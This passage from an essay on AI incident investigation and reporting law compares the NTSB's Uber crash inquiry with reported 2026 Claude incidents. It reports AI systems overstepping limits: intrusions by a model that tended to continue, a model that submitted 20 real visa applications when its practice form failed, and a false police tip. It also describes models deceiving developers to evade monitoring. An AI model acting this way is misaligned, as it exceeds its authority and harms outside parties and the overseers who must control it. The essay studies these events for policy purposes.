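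The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also mentioned Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Putting the operator first seems slightly at odds with the Board's conclusion that people are very bad at monitoring automation. Even when investigators assign no blame, readers can come away thinking that one person was mostly at fault.

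The driving system reported no faults during the trip, and the Board wrote that the system withheld emergency braking "in accordance with its design". Saying that the car did what Uber had programmed it to do doesn't explain the crash, because that would also have been true if the car had stopped in time. The changes Uber made afterwards are more useful for finding the causes. Uber made the system keep an object's history when its classification changed and allow for jaywalkers. It also removed the delay before braking and permitted hard braking to soften a collision. It changed the frequency of its radar so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It put a second person back in each car and began to monitor operators' attention.

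Nobody wanted Herzberg's death, but the crash does not clearly disprove the view that AI does only what it is programmed to do. The rules about tracking history and braking were hand-written, and the NTSB did not trace the misclassifications to training.

Reason's layers also fit the 2026 Claude incidents. An isolated network, a clear limit on targets, a model inclined to stop and a person watching the run could each have prevented the harm. But the network was open, the prompts set no clear limit on targets, Mythos 5 in particular tended to continue, and Anthropic found the intrusions only when it searched its old records. These gaps may have had a common cause, since people who believe a test cannot reach the outside world have less reason to take other precautions.

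### Who has to report an AI incident

An investigation cannot begin until someone reports the event. Laws in Europe and California now require some AI companies to report such events, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

| Law | Who reports to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure |
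| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

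The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the first duty will have little effect before then. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but it defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Claude intrusions injured nobody, so the law would probably not have required the developer to report them.

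New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting. An early draft of the federal FRONTIER Act would have overridden both, along with SB 53, on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. In China, providers of generative AI must promptly inform the authorities when they detect illegal content or misuse (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*, 2025). That duty mostly concerns what people do with AI, so a harmful action nobody requested might not trigger it.

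The American federal government changed its approach in October 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's new AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents, and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the reporting process. Within days, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance, but it is voluntary.

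NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the term excludes cases where an agent follows a command that an attacker hid in a web page. The American government therefore now has an official category for events that should never happen if the programmed-behaviour view is correct.

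In a test that Hoefer uses as an example, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The guidance counts such an event even if it affects nobody outside the company. It also covers near-misses, which Hoefer values because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, rather than what failed in a single accident.

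A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company little reason to discover problems sooner. Anthropic didn't notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police until late September, but it told the police in early October, so it would probably have met a 15-day deadline.

### Proposals for an investigation body

No public body investigates AI accidents in general the way the NTSB investigates crashes. METR is examining the Claude incidents because Anthropic engaged it, whereas the NTSB does not need a company's invitation and can subpoena evidence.

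Several bills in Congress would make more information about AI incidents available. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require companies that build the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about safety incidents, security breaches and any dangerous abilities they find, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office. PYMNTS reports that Moran introduced the bill on 25 June 2026. In July he and Rep. Ted Lieu proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report to the Department of Homeland Security. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Lieu's office, says companies would also have to preserve records, including model weights, to help investigators work out what happened. An investigator who has the weights can rerun the model from a chosen moment, as Anthropic did with Mythos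 5.

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the proposal closest to an investigation board, a November bill that also includes safeguards for the government's own AI agents. Such a board can be fragile. The earlier Cyber Safety Review Board, founded in 2022, published a critical report on security at Microsoft, but it had no subpoena power, and the government dismissed all its members in January 2025.

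Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, draw on reporting systems in other industries and recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), modelled on aviation and nuclear power, would make reporting compulsory for security threats that emerge after a system is in use. StateScoop reports that a proposed framework in Utah would have companies in the state's regulatory trial scheme pledge to publish investigation findings.

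An AI board might not be able to make anyone act on its findings. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB (2026) issued 50 safety recommendations, and in March 2026 it supported a bill to carry them out. But in July its chair was still urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing bills, Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for doing nothing since the Tempe crash to make developers apply before testing on public roads, and recommended that the state require this.

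### Does a no-blame inquiry let companies off?

Companies have reason to prefer an inquiry that cannot find them liable. A board might conclude that a developer had ignored a cheap precaution, but an injured person's lawyer would still have to prove this without using the report. The investigation itself can also favour the company. According to *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, aircraft manufacturers often take part in NTSB investigations and comment on the evidence, while pilots and their families rarely do and may not see the evidence until the end.

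The main reply is that investigators can lose evidence when people fear liability. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. An engineer who expects a lawyer to read the report may write less or look less hard for the cause. American aviation deals with this partly through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty if it was not a crime and did not cause an accident. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, many about events that no one would otherwise have heard of.

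It is harder to know how much legal protection AI companies need before they will disclose what went wrong. Anthropic published damaging details about Mythos 5 without a promise of immunity, but it chose what to publish and began its search only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Lawsuits don't reliably reveal causes either, because companies can settle before trial, as Character.AI and Google did in the Garcia case.

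A no-blame rule also doesn't guarantee honesty. The operator in Tempe told the NTSB that she had been using the company's tablet just before the crash, but its records contradicted her. She had good reason to be careful, because the rule could not protect her from prosecution, and she was the only person charged. Uber had much less to fear from the investigation than she did. So the objection is right that a no-blame inquiry can leave an unfair result in place, although here the criminal law produced the unfairness.

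A sensible compromise is to protect only the company's analysis. A company could report a near-miss, or explain frankly why its safeguards failed, without victims being able to use that explanation in a claim for damages. It would still have to keep its logs, test results and internal messages and produce them in court, so victims could sue using that evidence. The NTSB already requires companies that join its investigations to promise in writing not to withhold relevant information from it. An AI board could add a rule that victims get the factual evidence at the same time as the company's lawyers.
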